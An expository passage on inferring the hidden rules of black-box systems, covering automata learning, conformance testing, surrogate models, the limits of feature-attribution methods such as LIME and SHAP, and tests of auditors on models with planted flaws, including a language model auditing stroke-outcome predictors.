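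Many psychologists took the result as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* suggests other explanations and argues for a more favourable view of human rationality. That view has some merit, because trying cases that fit a guess can be a good test. If Wason's rule had been "even numbers that go up by two and stay below 50", then 60-62-64 would have fitted the guess and received a "no". In the original task, such tests cannot show that the guess is wrong, because the guess is narrower than the rule.

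A guess about the loan screener's rule can be too narrow or too broad. An observer who guesses "income and guarantor" and submits only forms with both will see every form approved, and will never discover that applicants can also qualify through a clean record. To discover this, the observer has to submit forms that should fail if the guess is right. The guess "income alone" is too broad, which the observer can discover by submitting forms that should pass if the guess is right. Because the observer doesn't know which mistake a guess contains, the tests should include both kinds of form.

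### Systems with memory

The screener's verdict on a form doesn't depend on earlier forms, but locks, login pages and network protocols respond to a sequence of inputs. For these systems, an observer has to work out what the system stores from earlier inputs as well as how it responds.

In 1987 Angluin published an algorithm for this task, now known as L*, which uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the observer resets the system, enters a sequence of inputs and sees the output. In an equivalence query, the observer proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is right. The answer is either "yes" or a counterexample, an input sequence for which the proposed machine gives the wrong output.

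One example is a lock with two buttons, A and B, that opens when someone presses A and then B. A wrong press resets it, and so does any press while it is open. The observer can see only whether the lock is open. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, gives a version of L* that runs as follows.

1. The observer finds that the lock is closed at the start, after A and after B. Nothing yet suggests more than one internal state, so the observer proposes a machine that is always locked.
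2. The answer is "no", with the counterexample AB. The proposed machine treats the lock after A as if it were back at the start. But pressing B opens the real lock after A and does nothing at the start, so these must be different states. From now on the observer uses an extra B to tell states apart.
3. The observer applies this test to every state found so far and to every state one press further on. After AB the lock is open, which makes it a third state.
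4. The observer checks what each button does in the third state. Both lead to a state that behaves like the start. Every press now leads to a known state, so the observer can draw the whole machine and propose it. The answer is "yes".

| Presses so far | Lock now | Lock after one more B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | closed | closed | start |
| A | closed | open | new state |
| B | closed | closed | same as start |
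| AA | closed | closed | same as start |
| AB | open | closed | new state |
| ABA | closed | closed | same as start |
| ABB | closed | closed | same as start |

Filling the table takes eleven different sequences, and the observer proposes a machine twice. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the observer never proposes more machines than the system has states. If a counterexample is long, the observer can use repeated halving to find the press at which the proposed machine goes wrong.

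In *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021), Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues replaced the table with a tree of everything the observer has tried. Their algorithm, L#, looks for pairs of points in the tree where the same further inputs produced different outputs, since two such points can't be the same state. Wissmann proved in Agda that it needs at most (k + 1)·n·(n + 1) + (n + 1)·⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 queries for a machine with k inputs and n states, where m is the length of the longest counterexample. For 10 inputs, 100 states and counterexamples of up to 1,000 inputs, the limit is 112,111 queries.

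All of these methods need a way to return the system to its starting state. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (Frohme, 2019) describes a coffee machine that breaks permanently if someone presses the button before adding water and a coffee pod. An observer who can't reset the machine can't learn anything more after discovering that this breaks it. Engineers often test software for embedded devices in a simulator instead, but restarting the simulator for every query can take a long time.

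Researchers have used this kind of learning on implementations of TCP, SSH and QUIC, protocols that computers use to communicate, and have found violations of the official specifications. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning Through Alphabet Refinement* (Henry, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) reports that current algorithms can't handle more than a few hundred different inputs and outputs. Systems made of several parts are especially hard to learn, because each part multiplies the number of joint states. Henry and colleagues wrote a program that works out what the parts might be and learns each one separately. In the best cases among the more than 630 systems they tested, it needed about 100,000 times fewer membership queries than learning the system as a whole.

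### Why nobody can confirm the machine

The observer of the two-button lock got the combination from somebody who already knew it. With a real black box, nobody can tell the observer whether a guessed machine is the right one. Testing can't fully make up for this, because Moore showed that no experiment can identify a machine from among all possible machines.

When a learner proposes a wrong machine, the counterexample it receives matters as much as the verdict. Wissmann proved that if the answer to a wrong proposal is only "no", no algorithm can learn every machine with a number of queries that grows as a fixed power of the machine's size. Even a system that reacts to a single secret sequence can require more queries than that.

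As with the lamp, the observer can use tests to check a proposed machine if they know an upper limit on the number of states. Suppose the two-button lock has at most three. The shortest path from the start to an open state never passes through the same state twice, so if the lock can open, it opens within two presses. The observer can check the "always locked" machine by trying A, B, AA, AB, BA and BB, and will find the combination. Once the table contains three different states, only one three-state machine fits it, so the observer needs no more tests.

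The number of queries this approach needs rises steeply with the limit. Yannakakis (2006) points out that identifying a combination lock with n states and d buttons means trying all d^(n−1) combinations. A six-digit lock with ten buttons has seven states and a million combinations, and each failed attempt rules out only one of them. If the lock clicked at every correct press, the observer could find the digits one at a time in at most 60 attempts. Even a little internal information, as with grey-box access, can therefore greatly reduce the number of queries.

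Engineers face the same difficulty in conformance testing, which checks whether a finished system follows its specification. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, explain that the usual methods assume the system has no more states than the specification, so a fault can produce a wrong output or lead to the wrong state but can't add a state. If the system has a reliable reset, the tester can bring it to each state in turn, apply each input, and use further inputs to check which state it ended up in. For n states and p inputs, the length of the test grows in proportion to p × n³, which is long for a large system but still feasible.

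Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, consider it unrealistic to assume that a system has only a few more states than its specification, because each extra yes/no variable in a program can double the number of states. If the specification has 100 states and a programmer has added one such variable, the system may have 200. A test that allows for 100 extra states has to include every sequence of about 100 inputs, which is around 10^100 sequences if there are ten possible inputs.

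Vaandrager and Melse propose that testers limit how far away the extra states can be instead of how many there can be. The tester assumes that every state is within k inputs of a state that a known set of input sequences can reach. If a single press leads from known states to all the extra ones, then k is 1, however many there are. They prove that two established ways of generating tests, the Wp and HSI methods, already catch every fault under this assumption. Combination locks are no easier to test this way, though, because a six-digit lock opens six presses from the start. The tester therefore needs k = 6, and the number of tests again grows exponentially with k.

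In practice, checking a guess can be harder than forming one. In *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015) studied a component that manages engine status in Océ printers and copiers. They used LearnLib, an open-source collection of learning algorithms, which was very good at constructing possible machines. But neither LearnLib nor any existing test method they tried could find counterexamples to some of the wrong ones. They had to implement another algorithm to learn a model of the component.

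### Rare exceptions

A rule for forms can also contain a hidden combination. Suppose a programmer has added an exception that approves anyone who gives ten particular answers, none of which concerns income, payment record or guarantor. A random form meets all ten conditions with probability 1/1,024, so the chance that q random forms all miss the exception is (1 − 1/1,024)^q, which falls to 5% at about 3,066 forms. An exception with 15 conditions requires about 98,000 forms for the same 95% chance of at least one hit. In general, k conditions require about 3 × 2^k forms, so each new condition doubles the number of forms needed.

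A hit is useful only if the observer notices it. The ordinary rule already approves three-eighths of all forms, and the exception doesn't change the result for those, so the first figure rises from 3,066 forms to about 4,900. The observer must also know the ordinary rule well enough to recognize an unexpected approval. Once they find one, they can easily identify the ten conditions by changing that form's twenty answers one at a time.

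Angluin shows that random tests can replace a question nobody can answer, which is whether a guess is right on every input. The observer then settles for a guess that is probably approximately correct. Suppose the observer will accept a guess that is wrong on at most 1% of forms, and wants no more than a 5% risk of accepting a worse one. The first guess then has to match the system on about 370 random forms. If it fails, the second has to match on about 440, and the number keeps rising because each new guess is another chance to accept a bad one.

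This guarantee applies only to forms drawn in the same way as the tests. An exception that affects one random form in 1,024 might affect one real applicant in ten, if the ten answers describe, say, a retired person who rents a flat. The observer can draw the tests from real applications instead, but is then even less likely to find an exception that affects a rare kind of applicant. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can also build a system with exceptions that no tester with a realistic amount of computing power could detect from its inputs and outputs.

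## Turning the answers into a stated rule

An observer who has collected enough inputs and outputs still has to state a rule that accounts for them. Observers usually do this by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the system's outputs, and offering it as a description of the system. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the system's.

Fidelity depends on the inputs the observer uses to measure it. The surrogate "approve anyone with a regular income" matches the loan screener on seven-eighths of all possible forms. It is wrong only about applicants who have a regular income but neither a clean payment record nor a guarantor. If 1% of the bank's real applicants are in that group, the surrogate's fidelity on real applicants is 99%, even though it leaves out two of the three criteria.

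### Formulas for human judges

In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested using simple formulas to find out what was on a corn judge's mind. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, mentions this in a review of what psychologists found when they took up the idea in the 1950s. They gave an expert a set of cases, each described by the same few numbers, and recorded the expert's rating J of each case. They then fitted a linear model:

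J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + A_kX_k

The X's are the numbers that describe the case, and the A's are weights. Linear regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the formula's ratings and the expert's.

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) describes two people who judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information about each. The formulas' ratings correlated 0.948 with Judge 15's and 0.829 with Judge 18's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The judges gave somewhat different ratings when they rated the same profiles again some days later. After Hoffman allowed for this inconsistency, the formula accounted for practically everything predictable in Judge 15's ratings, but left about 18% of the variation in Judge 18's unexplained.

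Hoffman warned that even a formula that matched a judge's ratings perfectly would not show how the judge thinks. If X and Y are positive, X + Y equals √(X² + Y² + 2XY), so no one could tell from the ratings which of the two the judge had calculated. He called such formulas "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures, so a chemist who knows only the formula can't tell which mineral a sample is.

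For the loan screener, regression over all possible forms gives a weight of 3/4 to income and 1/4 each to the clean record and the guarantor, and subtracts a constant 1/4. An applicant with an income and a guarantor then scores 3/4, and one with only an income scores 1/2. A cut-off between those scores reproduces all 1,048,576 verdicts.

Asking experts how they made their judgments didn't settle which rules they used. A counselling psychologist whom Hoffman calls D judged people's sociability from eight personality scores, and said he looked for patterns, such as pairs of scores that mattered only when both were extreme. Hoffman built a model from this description, and its ratings correlated 0.88 with D's, while those from a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think they are more complex than they are, but he also warned that the result doesn't show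 that D was adding up scores.

Linear models predicted experts' judgments well in many fields. *Determinants of linear judgment*, a review of 259 judgment tasks, reports an average correlation between people's judgments and the formulas fitted to them of 0.80 for all participants and 0.83 for experts. The formulas were sometimes even more accurate than the people whose judgments they were fitted to. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had rated how likely each of 861 patients was to be psychotic, based on 11 questionnaire scores. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31. Each formula was based only on the psychologist's ratings, but it applied the same weights every time, whereas people get tired or distracted.

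Dawes explained that linear models work when each piece of information affects the judgement in the same direction whatever the others are. Higher test scores, for example, usually favour an applicant. The exact weights may then not matter much. In one study of graduate students, weights fitted by regression predicted the faculty's later ratings with a correlation of 0.38, while equal weights reached 0.48. Dawes had earlier reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that even linear models with random weights could beat real judges. If very different weights predict about equally well, a good fit is weak evidence that an expert uses any particular set.

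A rule can also fit the answers well when another rule would fit them better. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalyzed the psychiatric data that Goldberg had used and found that models that accounted for how widely the scores in a profile were scattered fitted the clinicians' judgments better than the linear model did.

### Trees and programs

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. To fit one, the observer collects the system's verdicts on many inputs, finds the question that best separates the approvals from the refusals, and splits the inputs by their answers. The observer repeats this within each group until the group contains only one verdict or the tree is as large as a reader can follow.

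A common way to judge a split is by the chance that two forms drawn at random from the same group have different verdicts, where lower is better. For all the loan screener's forms together, the chance is 47%. Splitting them by income reduces the average to 19%, because nobody without an income gets a loan, while splitting them by payment record reduces it only to 44%. Income therefore goes at the top of the tree. Among applicants with an income, the record and the guarantor are equally useful, so the algorithm picks one arbitrarily and uses the other at the next step. The finished tree has three questions and reproduces every verdict. Income comes first because it separates the verdicts best, so its position is not evidence that the program checks it first.

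This step-by-step search can miss rules that depend on a combination of answers. Suppose another screener approves anyone who gave the same answer to two particular questions. For each question, half of the people who answered "yes" get a loan, and so do half of those who answered "no". Neither question looks useful alone, so the algorithm may split on an irrelevant one instead. An observer with query access can at least generate thousands of new forms for any branch with too few examples.

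Rules that involve loops or sequences of actions need a richer language than a tree. In program synthesis, a computer searches for a program that gives the same outputs as the hidden one. Hajipour, Malinowski and Fritz (2020), in *IReEn*, did this for programs in Karel, a language for moving a robot around a grid. Their method has four steps:

1. It submits random inputs to the hidden program and records the outputs.
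2. A neural network, trained on about a million programs with examples of what each does, proposes candidate programs that might explain the record.
3. It runs each candidate on the recorded inputs and counts the correct outputs.
4. It gives the network the cases that the best candidate got wrong, asks for new candidates, and repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds, keeping the best program found so far.

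The method found an equivalent program in 78% of cases. Hajipour and colleagues tested equivalence by comparing the programs on a large set of new inputs, and checked that these inputs exercised every branch of the hidden program. An outsider couldn't check the branches, and so might not know whether a particular answer was equivalent. The hidden programs also came from the same randomly generated collection as the training examples, so training had prepared the network well for them. Language models can now also write surrogates, in code or in plain words.

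### Explaining one decision at a time

A large neural network may have no short rule that covers all its outputs. Many methods therefore explain one output at a time, usually through feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to that output.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). Suppose a program has labelled an email as spam. LIME makes thousands of copies of the email with random words deleted and records the program's output for each. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. It then fits a linear model that uses at most a chosen number of words, and whose slopes are the words' scores.

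Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a straight-line fit may be poor even close to the input, and suggested reporting how well it matches the sampled outputs. The explanation also depends on which parts of the input are varied. LIME explains decisions about images by greying out patches, so it can't explain why a program labels sepia-toned pictures "retro" if the reason is their overall tone rather than any particular patch.

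Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different approach from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Their method, SHAP, starts from a baseline output, such as the average over all applicants. It then adds the applicant's actual answers one at a time and notes how much each one changes the expected output. The change can depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

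φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only these scores satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline, and a missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. With 20 features there are more than a million sets of features to evaluate, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample of them. Kernel SHAP does this by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, with a particular choice of weights.

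A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would give the desired output, without any scores. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000, who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. For the loan screener, a program can search for the smallest change by trying all 20 single changes to a form, then all 190 pairs, and so on.

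Suppose the applicant has no income, no guarantor and a missed payment. The search finds that adding an income and a guarantor would help, and that an equally small change, adding an income and clearing the record, would too. A missed payment stays on the record for a year, so the guarantor may be more useful to suggest. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals for this reason. Each one is true of the system, but it describes only two points in the table, the applicant's own form and the altered one.

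### Both conditions or either

Two different rules can get the same scores. Suppose a strict bank approves applicants who have both an income and a guarantor, and a lenient bank approves those who have at least one. An applicant with both gets a loan from each bank. The baseline is an applicant with neither. In the table, 1 means "approve" and 0 means "refuse".

| Applicant has | Strict bank | Lenient bank |
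|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 0 | 1 |
| Guarantor only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

At the strict bank, adding income first leaves the output at 0, and adding the guarantor then raises it to 1. If the guarantor is added first, the output stays at 0 until income is added. Each condition therefore contributes 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so its Shapley value is 1/2. At the lenient bank, whichever condition is added first raises the output to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each again has a Shapley value of 1/2.

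A linear fit that gives all four applicants equal weight doesn't help. The slope for income is the average output for applicants with an income minus the average for those without one. That is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 at the strict bank and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 at the lenient bank. The slope for the guarantor is also 1/2 at both banks. The two fits differ only in their constants, −1/4 and +1/4, which a list of feature scores leaves out.

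But if the applicant loses the guarantor, the strict bank refuses the loan and the lenient bank still approves it, so a single query is enough to tell the two rules apart.

Other settings can make the scores differ between the banks. LIME gives more weight to inputs near the applicant's own. If the weight halves for each condition an input fails, the slopes become 2/3 at the strict bank and 1/3 at the lenient one. The Shapley values also change if the baseline is the average of all four applicants.

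| Score for each condition | Strict bank | Lenient bank |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, baseline has neither condition | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, baseline is the average applicant | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Linear fit, weight halves with each lost condition | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Drop in output if the applicant loses the condition | 1 | 0 |

As the linear fit concentrates more closely on the applicant, its slopes approach the 1 and 0 in the last row. But someone who sees only a score of 1/3 or 3/8, without the settings that produced it, can't tell what would happen if the applicant no longer met one of the conditions.

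Each condition is necessary but not sufficient at the strict bank, and sufficient but not necessary at the lenient one. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) shows that a Shapley value measures how much a feature adds, on average, to the sufficiency of a random set of other features. The paper recommends reporting necessary and sufficient factors directly. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes methods that find these factors by searching for the smallest part of an input that preserves the output, or the smallest part whose removal changes it.

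Averaging over combinations can also give credit to features that made no difference to the decision. Suppose the loan screener refuses someone who has a clean record and a guarantor but no income. Neither the record nor the guarantor could have changed that decision. If the baseline is the average over all possible forms, each still gets a Shapley value of +1/24, against −11/24 for the missing income. The small positive scores reflect the fact that a clean record raises the chance of approval as long as the income is unknown, but they could mislead an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes/no inputs from four upwards, some rule even gives a feature that is irrelevant to a decision a larger score than a relevant one.

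### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input.

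The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

Suppose a user has only the attribution scores and wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's credit score. Any method of answering has some guaranteed success rate on models where the score rises, and another on models where it falls. By the theorem, these two rates can't add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin already reaches that limit, with a rate of 1/2 for each.

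To see why, suppose two models score credit from income alone, and both give 0.2 at €0 and 0.6 at €3,000. With €0 as the baseline, completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in both. But at €3,000, one model's score may still be rising with income, while the other's peaked at €2,500 and is now falling. The general proof similarly leaves the model unchanged near the input and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value.

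This is a worst-case result, and the scores might work better on real models than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked these predictions by changing the feature slightly and running the model again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

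The paper's remedy is to run the model at many nearby inputs, which works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In the paper's example, the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By the paper's formula, if only one feature is in question, five random trials have a 92% chance of detecting that it is sensitive. For ten features that may act together, it takes roughly 20,000 trials. The number of trials rises exponentially with the number of features, as it did for hidden combinations of answers on a form.

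### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One participant described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another.

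The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order and in which direction. The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted that they didn't know what to do.

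Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. At the lenient bank, 1/2, 1/8, 1/3 and 0 are all correct scores for a guarantor. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since the Shapley values and the equally weighted fit match exactly for both banks, but neither distinguishes one bank from the other. This is a problem for the approach in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which trains models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. The paper takes no position on the value of explanations and treats them as signals to use alongside other checks.

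A better test compares an explanation with the model. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which look reasonable to a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. One common test of faithfulness hides the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. Hiding them one at a time can miss words that make up for each other, just as changing a form one entry at a time can miss entries that do the same.

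Recent results vary widely with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored faithfulness on a scale where random attributions get about 0 and perfect ones 1. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality.

Researchers can measure the error more directly when they know the right answer. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applied both methods to a "glass-box" model of heart disease risk, whose structure shows exactly how important each factor is. With 500 samples, Kernel SHAP put about 93% of pairs of factors in the right order. LIME levelled off at about 81% however many samples it used, and found only about six of the ten most important factors. SHAP did better, but the test measured average importance across the whole model, which doesn't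 show what would change the decision for a particular applicant.

### Using a readable model instead

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that institutions making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use models that people can read directly. She pointed out that an explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%. She also disputed that readable models must be less accurate, writing that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or income. One of her examples was a short list of rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use.

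Her point about explanations is hard to dispute, and Lundberg and Lee also say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Whether she is right about accuracy depends more on the task. The heart disease study supports her for one kind of survey data, since it attributes high reported accuracy to leakage (information about the answer getting into the inputs) rather than to the type of model. But Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate, and nobody has a short list of rules that can recognise a face or write an essay.

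One reply is that an explanation can be useful without describing the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in the messages' headers and is unrelated to either subject. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing that word were about atheism. LIME didn't have to be exact to reveal this flaw, and anyone could confirm it by deleting the word and running the program again.

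Wachter and colleagues made a related argument two years before Rudin. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different result next time, and thought that none of these aims required a full account of the system's logic. That seems right for someone who only needs to know what income would be enough for approval, but less convincing for someone who wants to contest a refusal, because they can't tell from a true statement about income whether the bank also counts their address.

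Rudin's advice is also meant for whoever chooses the model. A bank can replace its neural network with three readable questions, but an applicant or an outside auditor has to work with the system the bank already uses. Even a readable model is still a black box to them if the bank keeps it secret.

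## Testing the method on models with a known flaw

An auditor who infers a rule for a real system usually can't check it against the true rule, and even a rule with high fidelity can miss an exception. Researchers therefore also test auditing methods on systems with a planted rule, meaning a rule or flaw they added themselves. Because they know what the auditor should find, they can count the hits, misses and false alarms.

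### How a planted-flaw test works

One way to plant a flaw in a model is through its training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird had sky behind it and every dog had a bamboo forest. They then showed it backgrounds without animals. The network still classified 97% of them by the planted rule, sky as bird and bamboo forest as dog, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

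Training doesn't always produce the intended flaw. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks to decide which radiotherapy requests a physicist should check. In three of them they tried to plant a hidden trigger, a narrow range of target volumes in which the network would fail to flag faulty requests. One of the three did so almost only when no part of the jaw lay in the target. Some of their earlier networks also had a second, unintended fault. An auditor who reported it would have been right, but a scorer using only the list of planted flaws would have counted the report as a false alarm.

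The other way to plant a flaw is to leave a finished model alone and change its output. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 image-recognition models this way. In one, an ordinary detector scores images for birds, and a second program lowers the score unless the bird is on a beach. Researchers then know the planted flaw much more exactly, though such flaws may be tidier than those training produces.

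The auditor must have no way to find out which models have flaws except by testing them. The researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as finding a flaw. Suppose they make a copy of the loan screener that refuses retired people who rent, and the auditor reports a problem with "tenants over 70". A common measure of how well two groups match is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one. If 600 applicants are retired renters, 1,000 are tenants over 70, and 500 are both, the index is 500/1,100, or 0.45. If the researchers require at least 0.5, the report counts as a miss. The minimum is arbitrary, but if they set it before they see any reports, they can't adjust it to suit the results.

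Finally, the test needs controls, which are models without a planted flaw. An auditor who reported every conceivable flaw in every model would never miss one, and only the controls would show that the reports were worthless. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found a version of this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag in the corner of X-ray images and others to ignore it. Feature attribution methods gave the tag high scores in the first group, but often in the second group too.

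To test automated auditors on a much larger scale than earlier tests, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) published FIND, a collection of more than 2,000 small functions with known descriptions. One function returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. Each auditor was a language model that chose inputs, saw the outputs and wrote a description. The best one, GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often got the main rule right but missed a small region where the function behaved differently. It also tended to start with everyday words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders and their relatives. Giving it a few well-chosen examples at the start raised its success on functions of this type from 56% to 89%.

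### Flaws in models of stroke patients

Models trained on real data are harder to describe than small artificial functions. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, gave this task to GPT-6 Astra, a more recent OpenAI model than GPT-4. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Their prediction models used 25 facts about each patient on entry, such as age, blood pressure and whether an arm was weak. Some predicted death within six months, and others predicted death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang trained the models on the 11,749 patients who joined by March 1995 and kept the other 7,686 for later tests.

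For each of the two outcomes, they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network, which gave eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models.

The models express risk as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the bad outcome. A 50% risk has log-odds of 0, and subtracting 1 lowers the risk to 27%. Each flawed copy had one of three kinds of flaw:

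- **Subgroup.** The copy subtracts 1 from the log-odds of patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half of their field of vision.
- **Step.** The copy adds or subtracts 1 for everyone above a cut-off, such as patients older than 69.
- **Reversal.** A known risk factor works backwards. If f(x) is the clean model's log-odds for a patient and f(x₀) is its log-odds for the same patient without the factor, the copy returns 2f(x₀) − f(x). Suppose drowsiness raises a patient's log-odds from −1.0 to −0.2 in the clean model. The copy returns 2 × (−1.0) + 0.2 = −1.8, so drowsiness now lowers the log-odds by 0.8.

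GPT-6 Astra could write code that sent invented patients to a model and received their log-odds, but it had no other access. It audited each model three times, in separate sessions. The prompt didn't mention planted flaws, and it was the same for a clean model and its flawed copies. An early version of the query tool displayed some of its own code whenever a call failed, including the part that added the flaw. Liu and Yang fixed this before the first audit. After the audits, they checked the record of all 1,219 calls and found no attempts to look inside the tool.

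A program checked the reports against rules that Liu and Yang had fixed beforehand. For a subgroup, the report needed a Jaccard index of at least 0.5 and a stated shift of −0.5 or lower. For a reversal, it had to name the factor. For a step, it had to name the right input and direction and give the cut-off to within 10% of the input's range.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses were on the same model, a logistic regression in which a visuospatial disorder (trouble judging where things are) lowered the predicted risk of death. This was the smallest reversal in the study, at 0.29 log-odds, and the next smallest was 0.44. The three audits of each model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so the result amounts to 23 successes in 24 independent cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

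Each audit also produced a surrogate. Liu and Yang measured its fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the model's log-odds that the surrogate reproduces. The average was 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a conventional formula that an analyst might fit. But GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42 in the analyst's formula. A formula of 128 terms is a testable description of the model, but it is too long for a doctor to understand at a glance.

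GPT-6 Astra seems to have recovered the faulty rule behind the missed reversal but failed to list it as a fault. The surrogates for the logistic regressions were off by only 0.01 log-odds on average, so the formula for that model almost certainly included the reversal.

### Too many reported problems

GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. It listed 1,132 problems in total, and the program could check 1,089 of them against the models. To pass, a reported subgroup or step had to amount to at least 0.25 log-odds in the model's average behaviour, and a factor reported as reversed had to lower the risk on average. Of the checkable reports, 655 (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail, and they went back to the models to see what the failed reports described.

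| Result of the check | Steps | Reversals | Subgroups | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 378 | 22 | 34 | 434 |
| Failed: present but too small | 409 | 0 | 3 | 412 |
| Failed: true for some patients only | 50 | 29 | 0 | 79 |
| Failed: not found in the model | 84 | 62 | 18 | 164 |
| All checkable reports | 921 | 113 | 55 | 1,089 |

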